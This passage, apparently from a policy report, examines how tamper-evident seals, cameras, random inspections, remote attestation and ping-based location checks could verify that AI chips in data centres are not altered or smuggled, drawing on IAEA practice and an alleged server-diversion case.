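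But the evidence behind "244 out of 244" is uneven. The team used 393 different attacks and proved only 7% of them in blind or double-blind tests with the people who actually used or inspected the seals. In another 7%, these people examined attacked seals in a less formal test and did not detect the attack. For 22%, the team demonstrated the attack and the users agreed that it would work. For 30%, a briefing convinced them. The team judged the remaining 34% on its own experience, because it had no user or application to test against.

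The times are also for a practised attacker. Devising an attack typically took minutes, but Johnston notes that becoming good at it often took much longer. The results suggest at least that a skilled person with ordinary tools could beat most seals of that period under the inspection procedures then in use.

The IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in every sealing system it authorises, so that it can address them. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, it often covers the likely removal routes with two devices, chosen so that a single form of tampering would not defeat both. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show how the seals perform in tests. The Los Alamos figures predate the IAEA's newest passive seal, so they are not evidence for or against it.

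### Would better inspections help?

Johnston thinks many of the weaknesses come from how people use seals. According to his team, 60% of the attacks have simple and cheap countermeasures, which more often involve changing how people install and inspect the seal than changing the seal itself. Another 27% have feasible countermeasures that are harder or more expensive, and the remaining 13% have no practical remedy.

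The team recommends training inspectors on samples of attacked seals so that they know what to look for. This seems likely to help, but neither the 1996 nor the 2006 paper measures how much more tampering trained inspectors find. The 60% figure is the share of attacks that the team believes could be countered, not a detection rate.

A seal that looks intact is good evidence that a tray has stayed closed only if an inspector would probably notice that the seal had been opened. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator has opened a particular tray. If the operator's engineers can restore the seal well enough to pass inspection nine times out of ten, a passed inspection lowers that chance only to about 9%. If the inspector would catch nine attempts out of ten, a passed inspection lowers it to about 1%.

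Johnston's team also proposes "anti-evidence" seals. An ordinary seal has to preserve the mark of an intrusion until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the mark or replace the seal. An anti-evidence seal instead starts with a secret that shows nobody has tampered yet, and erases it at the first sign of entry. The intruder then has no mark to hide and cannot restore the secret.

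One prototype seal, the Time Trap, used less than $8 worth of parts. It stores a different code for every minute, and the verifier knows the codes too. When someone opens the container, the seal displays the time and that minute's code, and erases all later codes. If an inspector opens the container and sees the correct code, nobody opened it earlier, because that would have erased the code. The inspector has to report the code to headquarters, which also proves that the inspection took place.

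The team had built nearly two dozen such prototypes by 2006. It reports that they are much more secure, but this is the inventors' own assessment, and the prototypes would need the same hostile testing that the team gave other people's seals.

### Seals that give false alarms

A seal can also fail by indicating tampering that never happened. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024), from Sandia National Laboratories, another US laboratory, describes a transparent seal filled with coloured beads that turn black on contact with air. Breaking the shell or pulling out the wire lets air in. The pattern of beads also identifies each seal.

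The team assembled 83 seals for testing. One wrongly changed colour when it left the air-free chamber, and four more did so when the team inserted the wire. The others worked at first, but after three or four months at room temperature, seals with openings for a wire could become dark enough for an inspector to suspect tampering. Heat sped up the darkening, which was visible within four days in seals kept at 55 °C.

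That would be a serious problem in a data centre, where a seal may spend years in the warm air behind a server. It would also help a dishonest operator, who could easily claim that a broken seal had failed by itself if seals often do.

White and colleagues recommend replacing seals regularly even when they work, because a seal that stays in place for years gives an intruder more time to plan an attack. They also recommend retiring old designs, because anyone who has found a weakness can keep using it for as long as the design remains in service. In *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (2006), Johnston warns that every seal can be defeated and that manufacturers and users overestimate how hard theirs are to beat.

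### Beating 500 seals instead of one

Some of the seals used in the Cold War can apparently be defeated. Petrie and Aarne know this, but think it would be difficult to tamper with a large fraction of the chips in a data centre without anyone noticing.

Part of the argument is about mistakes. Suppose the engineers restore 99% of seals perfectly, the inspector checks every seal and notices every flaw, and the mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that the inspector finds at least one flawed seal after the engineers have opened n trays is then

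1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This is 1% for one tray, 63% for 100 trays, and over 99% for 500 trays. Five hundred trays hold 2,000 chips, about as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

The weak point is the assumption that mistakes are independent. Some attacks succeed because the inspection procedure doesn't have inspectors check the right place, so the 500th seal will pass for the same reason as the first. Using two different kinds of seal on each tray helps, because the inspection procedure for one may cover what the other misses.

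The seals themselves also create little work for an attacker. At the Los Alamos median of 43 seconds per seal, a practised attacker could defeat 500 seals in about six hours and would spend $45 on extra supplies. Altering the hardware would take far longer. If two technicians need three hours to take a tray out of service, open it, alter the hardware and put it back, 500 trays take 3,000 working hours, or about two months for a team of ten. All ten people would know about the tampering, and each tray would be out of use while they worked on it.

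Petrie and Aarne are probably right about large-scale tampering, but mainly because of the people and downtime involved. Seals add to the risk because the team must avoid leaving a trace 500 times. They protect much less against an operator who needs to open only one tray, for example to extract a key.

### Where to put the seal

For a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in NVL72 systems, the number of seals depends on where they go. Sealing every chip takes 100,000 seals. Sealing every tray takes 25,000, close to the number the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021. Sealing every rack takes about 1,400, and sealing the doors of the building might take only a few dozen.

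A seal on the chip is closest to what the verifier wants to protect, and it can stay intact when a technician replaces a cable or a network card elsewhere in the tray. But the inspector has to open the tray to see it, and in a liquid-cooled system the chip is under a cooling plate. The seal also doesn't stop anyone from taking the chip out of the building.

A tray seal is easier to inspect. If its wire loops through both the tray and the frame of the rack, nobody can pull out the tray without opening the loop, so the seal also shows whether anyone has removed the tray. The rack must then be fixed to the floor, or someone could wheel it away with every tray seal intact.

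Sealing the rack needs the fewest seals of these three options, but a rack is a poor container because it has removable panels and openings for cables and coolant pipes. An inspector following the IAEA's rule to examine the whole container would have to check every panel and opening. Electronic seals could reduce the number of seals further. The EOSS supports a fibre loop more than a kilometre long, so one loop could run through a whole row of racks, but opening any rack would then break the loop for all of them.

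An ordinary seal is useless on a door that people use all day. An electronic seal could record each opening, but the verifier would learn little from such a long list without cameras to show who went in and what they carried out.

### What repairs do to a seal

At the previous section's invented failure rate of 2% of chips a year, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 2,000 chip failures a year, or five to six a day. Cables, pumps and network cards also fail, and each repair may require someone to break a seal.

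Repairs would require opening a much larger share of rack seals than tray seals. In the six months between two inspections, about 4% of trays would contain a failed chip, compared with just over half of the racks. If technicians repaired each failure promptly, the operator would have a legitimate reason to open the seals on all of these. Sealing racks requires fewer seals but gives up much of the continuity of knowledge that the seals are supposed to provide.

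The operator could instead leave failed chips in place until the next inspection, which would greatly reduce how often anyone has to break a seal. But the operator would have to pay for spare chips, as with a rack that nobody may open, and it could not leave a coolant leak for six months.

### Who may break and replace it?

The safest rule is to let only the verifier's inspectors remove or attach seals. But with five or six repairs a day, the inspectors would have to live next to the data centre.

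Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) considers Sweden's planned repository for spent nuclear fuel, where somebody will have to seal transport casks and later check and remove the seals, about once a day for decades. Sending IAEA inspectors each time would be a heavy burden, so the operator's staff could do it instead. The IAEA already allows an operator or state authority to attach an EOSS seal, as long as an inspector verifies it before anyone removes it.

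Johnston and colleagues point out that treaty monitoring reverses the usual security problem, because the party that might cheat owns the building where the seals are used, and the inspectors are outside it most of the time. Sometimes the host's staff handle the seals and inspectors may only watch. They consider this a serious weakness, because few if any seals are designed to work when the installer is dishonest. They suggest anti-evidence seals, surprise inspections, and a rule that used parts be kept for inspectors to examine.

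A workable procedure for AI servers might combine these ideas. The technician reports the fault before opening the tray, and an electronic seal records when the tray was open. The technician keeps the failed part, closes the tray and restarts the seal. At the next visit, the inspector compares the seal's record with the repair reports and examines the failed parts. If a tray was open for 40 minutes on a night with no reported fault, the operator would need to explain why.

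When a fault was reported, the inspector cannot learn from the comparison what happened during those 40 minutes. A technician could replace a broken cable and alter a chip during the same visit. To rule this out, the inspector would need to check the hardware or watch a recording of the repair.

### The proposed enclosure project

Petrie and Aarne recommend a quick retrofit that would create a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres. It would take two to ten person-years of work over one to three years. They would use proven technology as far as possible, and suggest looking at seals, locks and cameras, including those used under nuclear treaties.

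The project would begin by studying how data centres protect and maintain their AI hardware today. The team would then test promising designs in realistic conditions, along with repair rules that stop an operator from using maintenance to hide tampering. Ideally, an outside "red team" of hired attackers would try to defeat the whole system. The project is meant to produce specific recommendations and evidence that the design is secure and does not disrupt the data centre too much.

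This is the right order of work, since the Los Alamos tests suggest that a seal's price and its maker's confidence are poor guides to its security. Red-team tests should cover the repair procedure as well as the enclosure, and should include inspectors who do not know which seals the team has attacked. Without such inspectors, the attackers would again have to judge their own success.

The estimate of two to ten person-years covers only development, and running the system would take much more. If an inspector needs five minutes per seal, checking 25,000 tray seals takes about 2,100 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Two full inspections a year would require at least two full-time inspectors at a single site, unless they checked only a sample.

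It is unclear whether anyone has built or tested such an enclosure since Petrie and Aarne published the proposal in April 2025. Ansari noted a year later that prototypes were missing for functions inside the chip, such as metering, but these are much harder to develop than a sealed tray. Happel's 2026 proposal is for tamper-proof enclosures, which are more ambitious than the seals and repair rules that Petrie and Aarne want to try first.

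## How do cameras and inspections support seals?

An electronic seal can record when someone opened a server tray, but not what they did inside. A camera facing the rack could show who opened the tray and what they took out.

A camera alone would be of limited use, because someone would have to find the few minutes that matter among months of footage. With the seal's record, a reviewer knows where to look. The IAEA links its electronic seals to its cameras (Fournier, 2016, *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7*).

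### An unbroken record

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) names two ways to maintain continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that nobody has moved or altered an item since the last check. Containment uses physical barriers, such as a container or a storage room, usually with a seal that shows whether someone got through. Surveillance means watching the item, in person or with recording devices.

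Inspectors must first count and measure the nuclear material. They then seal it and leave cameras running, so that they don't have to measure everything again at the next visit. This saves a lot of work for a small staff. In 2021, about 275 IAEA inspectors regularly went into the field, and they had more than 1,300 facilities and other locations to cover. According to the American Nuclear Society, the IAEA has 1,563 surveillance cameras and monitors 137 facilities remotely.

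Without continuity of knowledge, an inspection shows only what was in the building that day. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* cites a report by the news site The Information about thousands of restricted Nvidia chips that DeepSeek allegedly used. According to the report, companies that develop server equipment inspected the chips in data centres in unspecified countries, and someone then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. The story is unproven, and GeoComply has an interest in it because it sells location checks. Gizmodo notes that Nvidia called reports of this kind "far-fetched" in December 2025. If the report is right, the inspectors could have described everything they saw correctly and still missed the diversion, because it happened after the inspection.

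### Inside an IAEA camera

The IAEA's cameras operate for months in buildings that the inspected party owns, staffs and supplies with electricity, so each camera sits in a housing that shows whether someone has tampered with it. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, the housing also records details of any tampering, so that both the agency and the inspected state can trust the pictures. A protected core inside the camera holds the optical sensor, critical electronics and secret keys. Long-life batteries keep the camera running if the power fails or someone cuts it.

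The camera also has to protect each picture after taking it, so it uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from the image. If anyone later changes the image, the signature no longer matches, and they cannot produce a new one without the key. Encryption is a separate step that hides the picture from outsiders. According to the 2011 IAEA handbook, data from unattended equipment crosses transmission paths that the agency does not control, so the agency requires authentication everywhere and adds encryption where a state wants confidentiality. The newest cameras described by Fournier use three layers of cryptographic protection.

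Some camera systems send their data to the IAEA and keep a copy as a backup, while others store the data until an inspector comes. Software then picks out the pictures in which something moved, and inspectors compare these with the activities the operator reported.

The cameras take still pictures, at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more, because stills use less battery power than video and are easier to analyse. Long intervals are good enough in a storage facility where moving anything requires a crane, but they would not work for AI servers, because a practised attacker can defeat many seals in less than a minute and one person can carry away an AI chip. A camera in a data hall would probably need to take a picture every few seconds.

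If one camera can watch ten racks, the site with 100,000 AI chips in about 1,400 racks would need 140 cameras. At one picture per second each, they would take about 12 million pictures a day, almost all of an empty aisle. The most important footage shows technicians repairing chips. If they make five or six repairs a day and each takes 40 minutes, this footage would last at most four hours, and a reviewer could watch it all.

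Cameras record movement but not radiation, so the IAEA also installs radiation detectors. Reviewers use the pictures to find the cause of a change in the readings. A data centre could use power meters in the same way. If a rack's consumption drops by about five kilowatts at 2 a.m., someone has probably switched off a tray, and the reviewer can check the footage to see who was there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) already proposes such meters for another purpose, checking that an operator has declared all the computing its chips did.

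### When the record breaks

Cameras also fail for innocent reasons, such as a dead battery or a cable that a cleaner pulls out. The IAEA's equipment regularly sends status messages so the agency can discover a failure or tampering early enough to respond.

A gap in the record does not prove wrongdoing, but the IAEA treats it as an anomaly, which inspectors ultimately resolve by verifying the material again. A second device may make this unnecessary. If a camera fails for six hours but the seals on the trays it was monitoring stay closed, the verifier still has some evidence for those hours. However, that evidence depends on how reliable the seals are, and a dishonest operator would choose those hours to tamper with them.

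The number of seals the verifier has to re-examine after a recording failure depends on how the cameras are set up. If one camera watching ten racks fails, the verifier has to check the seals on 180 trays, which takes 15 hours at five minutes per tray. If all 140 cameras depend on one recorder and it fails, the seals on all 25,000 trays need checking. Separate recorders and backup power are therefore worth having even if nobody attacks the cameras.

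Rechecking AI chips is harder than rechecking uranium. An inspector can weigh a container of uranium and measure its radiation, which shows fairly directly whether some is missing. No comparably simple measurement shows whether someone has altered a chip. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scan of a chip's layout with its design among the unsolved research problems. An inspector can count the chips and look for obvious damage, but after a break in continuity, the verifier may be unable to rule out subtle alterations. The verifier might then have to replace the chips or stop relying on them.

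### Whose cameras are they?

Data centre operators typically already have cameras at entrances, loading bays and some of the aisles between racks to catch thieves and intruders. A loading-bay camera would also help a verifier, since nobody can divert thousands of chips without taking them out of the building. But an aisle camera may not show which tray a technician opened, and recorders overwrite old footage. If a recorder keeps 90 days of footage, an inspector who visits every six months can review only about half the time since the last visit.

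The larger problem is that the operator decides where the cameras point, when they are down for maintenance and which files to hand over. That is acceptable for catching thieves or dishonest employees, but not for checking on the operator itself.

Even so, ordinary footage can help investigators. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) describes an alleged scheme to send American AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded one defendant and a broker preparing the replicas. The department does not say whose cameras these were. No court has yet tested the allegations,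 but if they are accurate, the footage served as evidence after the real servers had gone.

A verifier could install its own cameras, as the IAEA does, but an operator would have good reasons to object. Pictures of a data hall could reveal how many chips the operator has bought, when it expands, what unreleased hardware it is testing, how it arranges its network and which customers visit. They could also show guards' routines, which would be useful to a burglar. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this kind of conflict the transparency-security tradeoff, in which what a state reveals to prove its compliance may make it less secure. But a camera pointed at closed metal trays reveals little about models, data and code, which Baker and colleagues most want to protect.

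Some of the objections have practical answers. A camera can point only at the front of the racks. The encrypted footage can stay in the building, and the verifier can ask to see only the minutes around an unexplained seal opening. The IAEA also has written arrangements for sharing equipment with a state or an operator, with extra measures to keep its conclusions independent. But a verifier that leaves all footage on site has to trust that the stored copy survives, so it would want at least the signatures and status messages sent to it as they are produced.

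### Real footage of fake servers

Ordinary security video is weak evidence against the party that recorded it. Security Business' *Building Trust into Modern Video Surveillance Systems* (2026) explains that cameras usually stream to a recorder, and software on a central system exports clips. If that system signs a clip, the signature proves only that nobody changed the clip after export. Someone could have altered the video between the camera and the central system, and AI tools now make convincing alterations easy.

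The article's remedy is to sign the video inside the camera with a key unique to that device, as the IAEA does. Changing even one frame then invalidates the signature. The author is an executive at the camera maker Axis, so he has a commercial reason to recommend newer cameras, but the argument is sound.

A valid signature shows that a particular camera recorded the video, but not that the scene was genuine. Video of a warehouse full of dummy servers would still have a valid signature. The verifier also has to know where the camera is and that nobody has extracted its key, which is why the IAEA seals the camera as well as signing the pictures.

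### Inspecting by video call

An inspector could check a data centre remotely by asking the operator's staff to walk through it with a phone. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares this with two other ways of checking where exported chips are. All three should be possible within about a year.

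On-site inspections are effective but labour-intensive and expensive, so Avellar would reserve them for high-risk exports. Remote video inspections need fewer resources but are easier to fake, by staging a scene or generating the video with AI. The remaining option is signal timing, in which trusted servers measure how long a chip takes to reply and use this to calculate the maximum distance it could be from them. This is relatively inexpensive and gives nearly real-time information, but it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

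An inspector can make a video call harder to fake by directing it. The inspector can pick racks at random, ask the technician to pull out a particular tray, and read out a fresh code for the technician to write on a label. An earlier recording could not follow these instructions, and a system that generates video would have to respond convincingly within seconds. This is a sensible precaution, but it is unclear how long it will stay effective as AI video improves. It also does not detect physical replicas, or real chips in the wrong building.

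Avellar suggests layering the methods, for example by using signal timing to find anomalies and then following up with a video call or a visit. This would save inspectors many unnecessary trips, but if the first layer misses a problem, nobody will visit. In the alleged dummy-server scheme, the servers were supposedly in storage, so there would have been no signals to time. Inspectors should therefore also visit some randomly chosen sites without waiting for an anomaly.

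### How many trays to check

Inspectors who do visit a large site cannot look at everything, but they can check a random sample, as the IAEA does.

Suppose a site has N sealed trays and the operator has altered d of them. The inspector picks n trays at random, and a check of an altered tray finds the tampering with probability q. The chance that any one pick is an altered tray is d/N, so the chance that it exposes the operator is qd/N. The operator escapes only if all n checks fail to expose it. The chance of detection is therefore about

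1 − (1 − qd/N)ⁿ.

This is an approximation, because the inspector does not check the same tray twice, but it is close when the sample is a small share of the site's trays. The table shows the result for a site with 10,000 trays.

| Altered trays (d) | Chance that a check finds tampering (q) | Trays checked (n) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 300 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 300 | 78% |
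| 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 300 | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 300 | 3% |

The IAEA first chooses how likely it wants to be to pick at least one altered item, then calculates the sample size. If 100 of 10,000 trays were altered, its formula gives 296 checks for a 95% chance of picking at least one. The agency usually uses lower probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90%, which would take 23, 70 and 228 checks respectively. It warns that the true chance of detection can be lower than the chosen level, because inspectors may not recognise an altered item when they examine it.

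An inspector can detect large-scale tampering by checking a small fraction of the trays. The number of checks needed depends on the share of trays the operator has altered and hardly at all on the size of the site. If the operator altered 500 of 25,000 trays, 149 checks that never miss tampering would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered tray. At five minutes each, they would take between 12 and 13 hours. If each check finds tampering only half the time, the inspector needs about twice as many checks, which would take about 25 hours.

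Sampling gives almost no protection against an operator who alters a single chip, perhaps to extract a key. Even with perfect checks, an inspector would have to examine 9,500 of 10,000 trays to have a 95% chance of finding the altered one. Repeated visits help a little. Eight visits with 300 perfect checks each give a chance of about 22%, if the trace lasts that long, but by then the operator has had the key for years. A verifier worried about key extraction would do better to rely on a device that erases its key when someone opens it.

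### When more checks don't help

A value of 0.5 for q can mean two things. The operator's engineers may repair half the seals badly, so that each altered tray in the sample has an independent 50% chance of being caught. Doubling the sample then makes up for the weak check. Alternatively, there may be a 50% chance that the engineers know a method that the inspection procedure cannot detect. In that case, 300 checks give a detection chance of about 48%, compared with 78% if the chances are independent, and checking all 10,000 trays would raise it only to 50%. The inspector would then need a different kind of check, such as looking at the footage or opening a few trays.

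The alleged dummy-server scheme shows how this can happen. According to the Department of Justice, the conspirators used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then attached them to the dummy servers and their boxes. The dummies did not work, so inspectors could have detected them by connecting a few randomly chosen servers to power, but not by reading more labels. An inspector with one day would therefore learn far more from switching on 30 servers than from reading 3,000 labels.

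The formula assumes that an untouched tray always passes, so it ignores false alarms. If 1% of seals fail by themselves, an inspector who checks 300 trays at an honest site will find about three broken seals. If the operator has also altered 1% of the trays, and the checks catch every alteration, the inspector will find about six. But an honest site would also produce six or more about 8% of the time, so the count alone is not good evidence of cheating.

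Under the IAEA's follow-up plan for such cases, inspectors who find a defect take a further sample. In a data centre, they could also look up each of the six trays in the repair reports and watch the footage. If the footage shows that nobody touched a tray between two inspections, its seal probably failed by itself. If it shows two people working on the tray on a night with no reported fault, that tray alone may justify a much larger investigation. The operator might also agree to release the relevant footage, since only a handful of seals are broken.

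### Why short notice matters

Sampling works only if the evidence is still there when the inspector arrives. The IAEA therefore considers how long evidence lasts as well as how often inspectors look for it. A cut in a casing may last for years, but missing chips are evidence only until someone returns them or substitutes replicas.

Suppose an operator lends several hundred trays to a forbidden user for 100 days a year. If inspectors come every June and December, it can always have the trays back in time. If they come on two randomly chosen days, without enough warning for it to retrieve them, the chance that at least one visit falls within the 100 days is

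1 − (265/365)² ≈ 47%.

With four such visits it is 72%. The operator also has to worry about every day of the loan, so the deterrent may be stronger than the percentages indicate.

Inspection dates have to be unpredictable, and the notice has to be short. An operator can prepare if a random date is announced three weeks ahead, or if unannounced inspections always fall on the first Monday of June. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at facilities with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week elsewhere. Its standard agreements also allow it to carry out some routine inspections without notice.

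At some fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA combines short-notice random visits with what it calls mailbox declarations. The operator regularly submits its operating data before it knows whether an inspection will follow, so it cannot adjust the data to fit the visit. An inspector who does come compares the data with what is in the building. A data centre could similarly submit a daily list of which trays are in which racks and which trays its technicians have opened. If an inspector that afternoon found an empty slot where the list showed a tray, the operator would already have made a false statement and could not retract it.

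An operator with two sites could try to show inspectors the same chips at both. For nuclear material, the IAEA counters this by inspecting both sites at the same time or within a short period. Serial numbers make this harder to do with chips, if the inspector reads them from something more reliable than a sticker.

The alleged dummy-server scheme is a good argument for short-notice inspections, but it also shows their limits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account of the indictment, says that the relabelling took place before the Commerce Department's check in December 2025. With less warning, the broker and his colleague would have had less time to relabel, but they allegedly already had the replicas, left over from the manufacturer's audit in August. Inspectors making a surprise visit might have found dummies with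 the wrong labels, or a warehouse that looked full, so they would still have needed a test that a replica could not pass.

Surprise visits also place a greater burden on the host. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that governments may see on-site inspections as intrusive and object on grounds of privacy and sovereignty. A foreign inspector may need a visa, and a data centre has legitimate reasons to check visitors' identities before letting them in. An operator can use these formalities to delay an inspector for hours while its staff hide evidence of violations. Cameras inside can record what the staff do during the delay, provided the operator cannot switch them off.

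## What can a chip prove about itself from a distance?

A modern data-centre AI chip contains a secret key, which it can use to produce signatures that a replica cannot. The dummy servers in the alleged smuggling scheme carried real labels but could not have produced such signatures. Avellar suggests that inspectors first screen chips by serial number, then have switched-on chips confirm their identity with the key.

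With remote attestation, a verifier can check a chip's signed statements from another continent, without sending anyone into the building. If the verifier also times the reply, it can calculate the chip's maximum possible distance.

### From the factory key to the signed report

Remote attestation takes five steps.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and a matching public key. The secret key stays in the chip. The manufacturer issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip of a particular model.
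2. Whenever the chip starts, it calculates a short number, called a hash, from its firmware and stores it where later software cannot change it. Altered firmware would give a different hash. Engineers call this a measured start-up.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip puts the random number and the hashes into a report and signs the report with its secret key.
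5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks that the report contains the right random number and the hashes of approved firmware.

Without the random number, an operator could save one report in January, sell the chip in February and keep sending the verifier the old report.

If the secret key has never left the chip, a valid report shows that this particular chip is switched on, can reach the verifier and started with approved firmware. It does not show where the chip is, so a chip moved from Malaysia to China would still send the same kind of report. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation covers the chip's identity, firmware and configuration, but not its location.

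The report doesn't identify the owner either, because the certificate comes from the manufacturer and a resale doesn't change the key. It reveals little about what the chip is used for, since the same firmware can support a weather forecast or a forbidden training run. It also doesn't show whether the casing is intact. If the operator's engineers opened our tray in March and left the firmware alone, April's reports would look the same as February's, unless the enclosure had a sensor whose readings went into the report.

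Approved firmware can also have flaws, and an operator may try to reinstall a flawed version after the manufacturer has fixed it. H100 chips appear to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it probably not secure enough and warns that verifiers could need new chips.

### What a fast reply rules out

Ping-based location verification adds a stopwatch to attestation. The verifier sets up servers, called landmarks, at known places. A landmark sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to come back. The chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark is then

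speed of the signal × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, it can cover 2,000 km in total, so the chip is within 1,000 km.

Suppose a buyer has promised to keep its chips in southern Malaysia, and the verifier has a landmark in nearby Singapore. Hainan, a large island in southern China, is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark, which rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it. A reply after 25 milliseconds only limits the distance to 2,500 km, so the chip could be in either Malaysia or Hainan.

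The operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive before the signal has had time to travel. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. Signals travel faster through air, at about 300 km per millisecond, but the round trip would still take more than 17 milliseconds.

Alpay and Alpay call timing one-sided evidence. A fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. To find smuggled chips, a verifier therefore has to require every chip to send a fast enough reply from time to time and investigate those that don't, rather than look for chips that appear to be in China.

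Avellar warns that an operator with unusually fast private connections could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This is mainly a problem if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds when estimating the chip's position. A distance limit based on the speed of light would still hold, but would often be less precise.

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the idea to Apple's Find My function, but Find My shows a point on a map, while a timed reply only places the chip somewhere within a circle around a landmark. With several landmarks, the chip has to be where the circles overlap. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

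A circle is precise enough to rule out a forbidden country 2,000 km away. It is less useful in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. Even a landmark in the same city would have to receive the chip's reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and that includes the time the chip takes to sign it.

### Tests and costs

Alpay and Alpay tested how closely they could locate rented AI chips. In one test, they timed connections from a machine in Sofia to 30 distant points. The tightest distance limit was 3,168 km, which ruled out nine of ten false locations, including Singapore and New York, but not Reykjavik.

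They did much better with RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices around the world. Using 168 of these devices, they placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all eleven false locations in that test. The closest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the chip was at most 79 km from it. For an older V100 in an area with fewer devices, the result was 270 km.

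These are impressive figures for a public network, but the devices timed the connection to the host computer rather than a signed reply from the chip, and the machines' owners were not trying to deceive anyone. Another device reported a reply so fast that its registered location must have been wrong, so Alpay and Alpay discarded it. A verifier would need to check its landmarks more strictly, because anyone who controlled one could falsify its measurements.

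The H100 already has the key that attestation needs, and researchers have demonstrated a signed and timed check on it. Avellar calls this prototype rudimentary. According to Transformer, the prototype used ordinary Google Cloud servers, so a first version might not need a dedicated network.

A dedicated network would not be very expensive either. Transformer reports an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar adds less than $1 million for developing the firmware. Even at the upper end of the IAPS estimate, running the network to check a million chips would cost about $12.50 per chip per year.

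IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives a lower figure of less than $1 million for setting up a software-only scheme and maintaining it for several years. That would not pay for even 100 dedicated landmarks for one year, so the figure is presumably for a smaller scheme. None of these figures seems to include the cost of investigating chips that fail the check.

Estimates of the time needed vary more. IAPS thought six months might be enough, and Avellar allows about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the method as highly feasible but estimates two to four years. Much of the difference may depend on whether existing chips protect the key well enough, because an update can add a location check to an H100 but cannot strengthen the key's physical protection.

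### Nvidia's monitoring software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that lets data centre operators monitor all their AI chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the software would estimate where the chips are by using their attestation features and the communication delay to Nvidia's servers. The location feature would come first to the Blackwell generation, which has stronger attestation, and Nvidia was looking into support for older chips.

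Customers decide whether to install the software. An honest operator might install it to track its inventory, but a smuggler would not. The location feature could help against diversion if sellers made it a condition of sale, because a missing reply would then be a reason to ask questions.

In October 2026, the feature was still unreleased, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. The security firm Lava had just used a much cruder method to find 32 B300 chips, which need a US licence for export to China. Operators had left another Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet, so anyone could see which chips it was monitoring.

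The internet addresses pointed to China, but according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava itself warned that this is not definitive, because traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere. Lava also said the finding does not establish an export violation. The monitoring data included no signature from the chips and no timing data that could narrow down their location. Nvidia did not deny the finding, but told Tom's Hardware that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has.

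### Recognising a chip without its key

A chip can also be recognised by small manufacturing differences that affect how it runs. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes using these differences as a hardware fingerprint, so that the check no longer depends on a stored key.

The program makes the chip's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs slightly from chip to chip, and the list of results is the fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would run the program with many starting numbers, called seeds, and record the results. The verifier would later send one of these seeds and compare the new result with the recorded one. Using a fresh seed each time prevents the operator from reusing an old answer, as the random number does in attestation.

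Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. They matched single runs correctly 98.8% of the time, and made no errors when they used the better match of two runs.

This is promising for a first test, but a real scheme would have to tell apart far more than 24 chips. At 98.8%, daily checks of 100,000 chips would produce about 1,200 wrong matches a day. The 100% result came from so few chips that its confidence interval extends down to 98.5%. Tee and Happel say they still need to test whether fingerprints stay the same after transport or a restart and at different temperatures.

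The test also differed slightly from what a verifier needs, because it looked for the closest match among registered chips, and even an unregistered chip has a closest match. A verifier would need a limit on how different a result can be before it rejects the chip, and an estimate of how often an impostor's result would fall within that limit.

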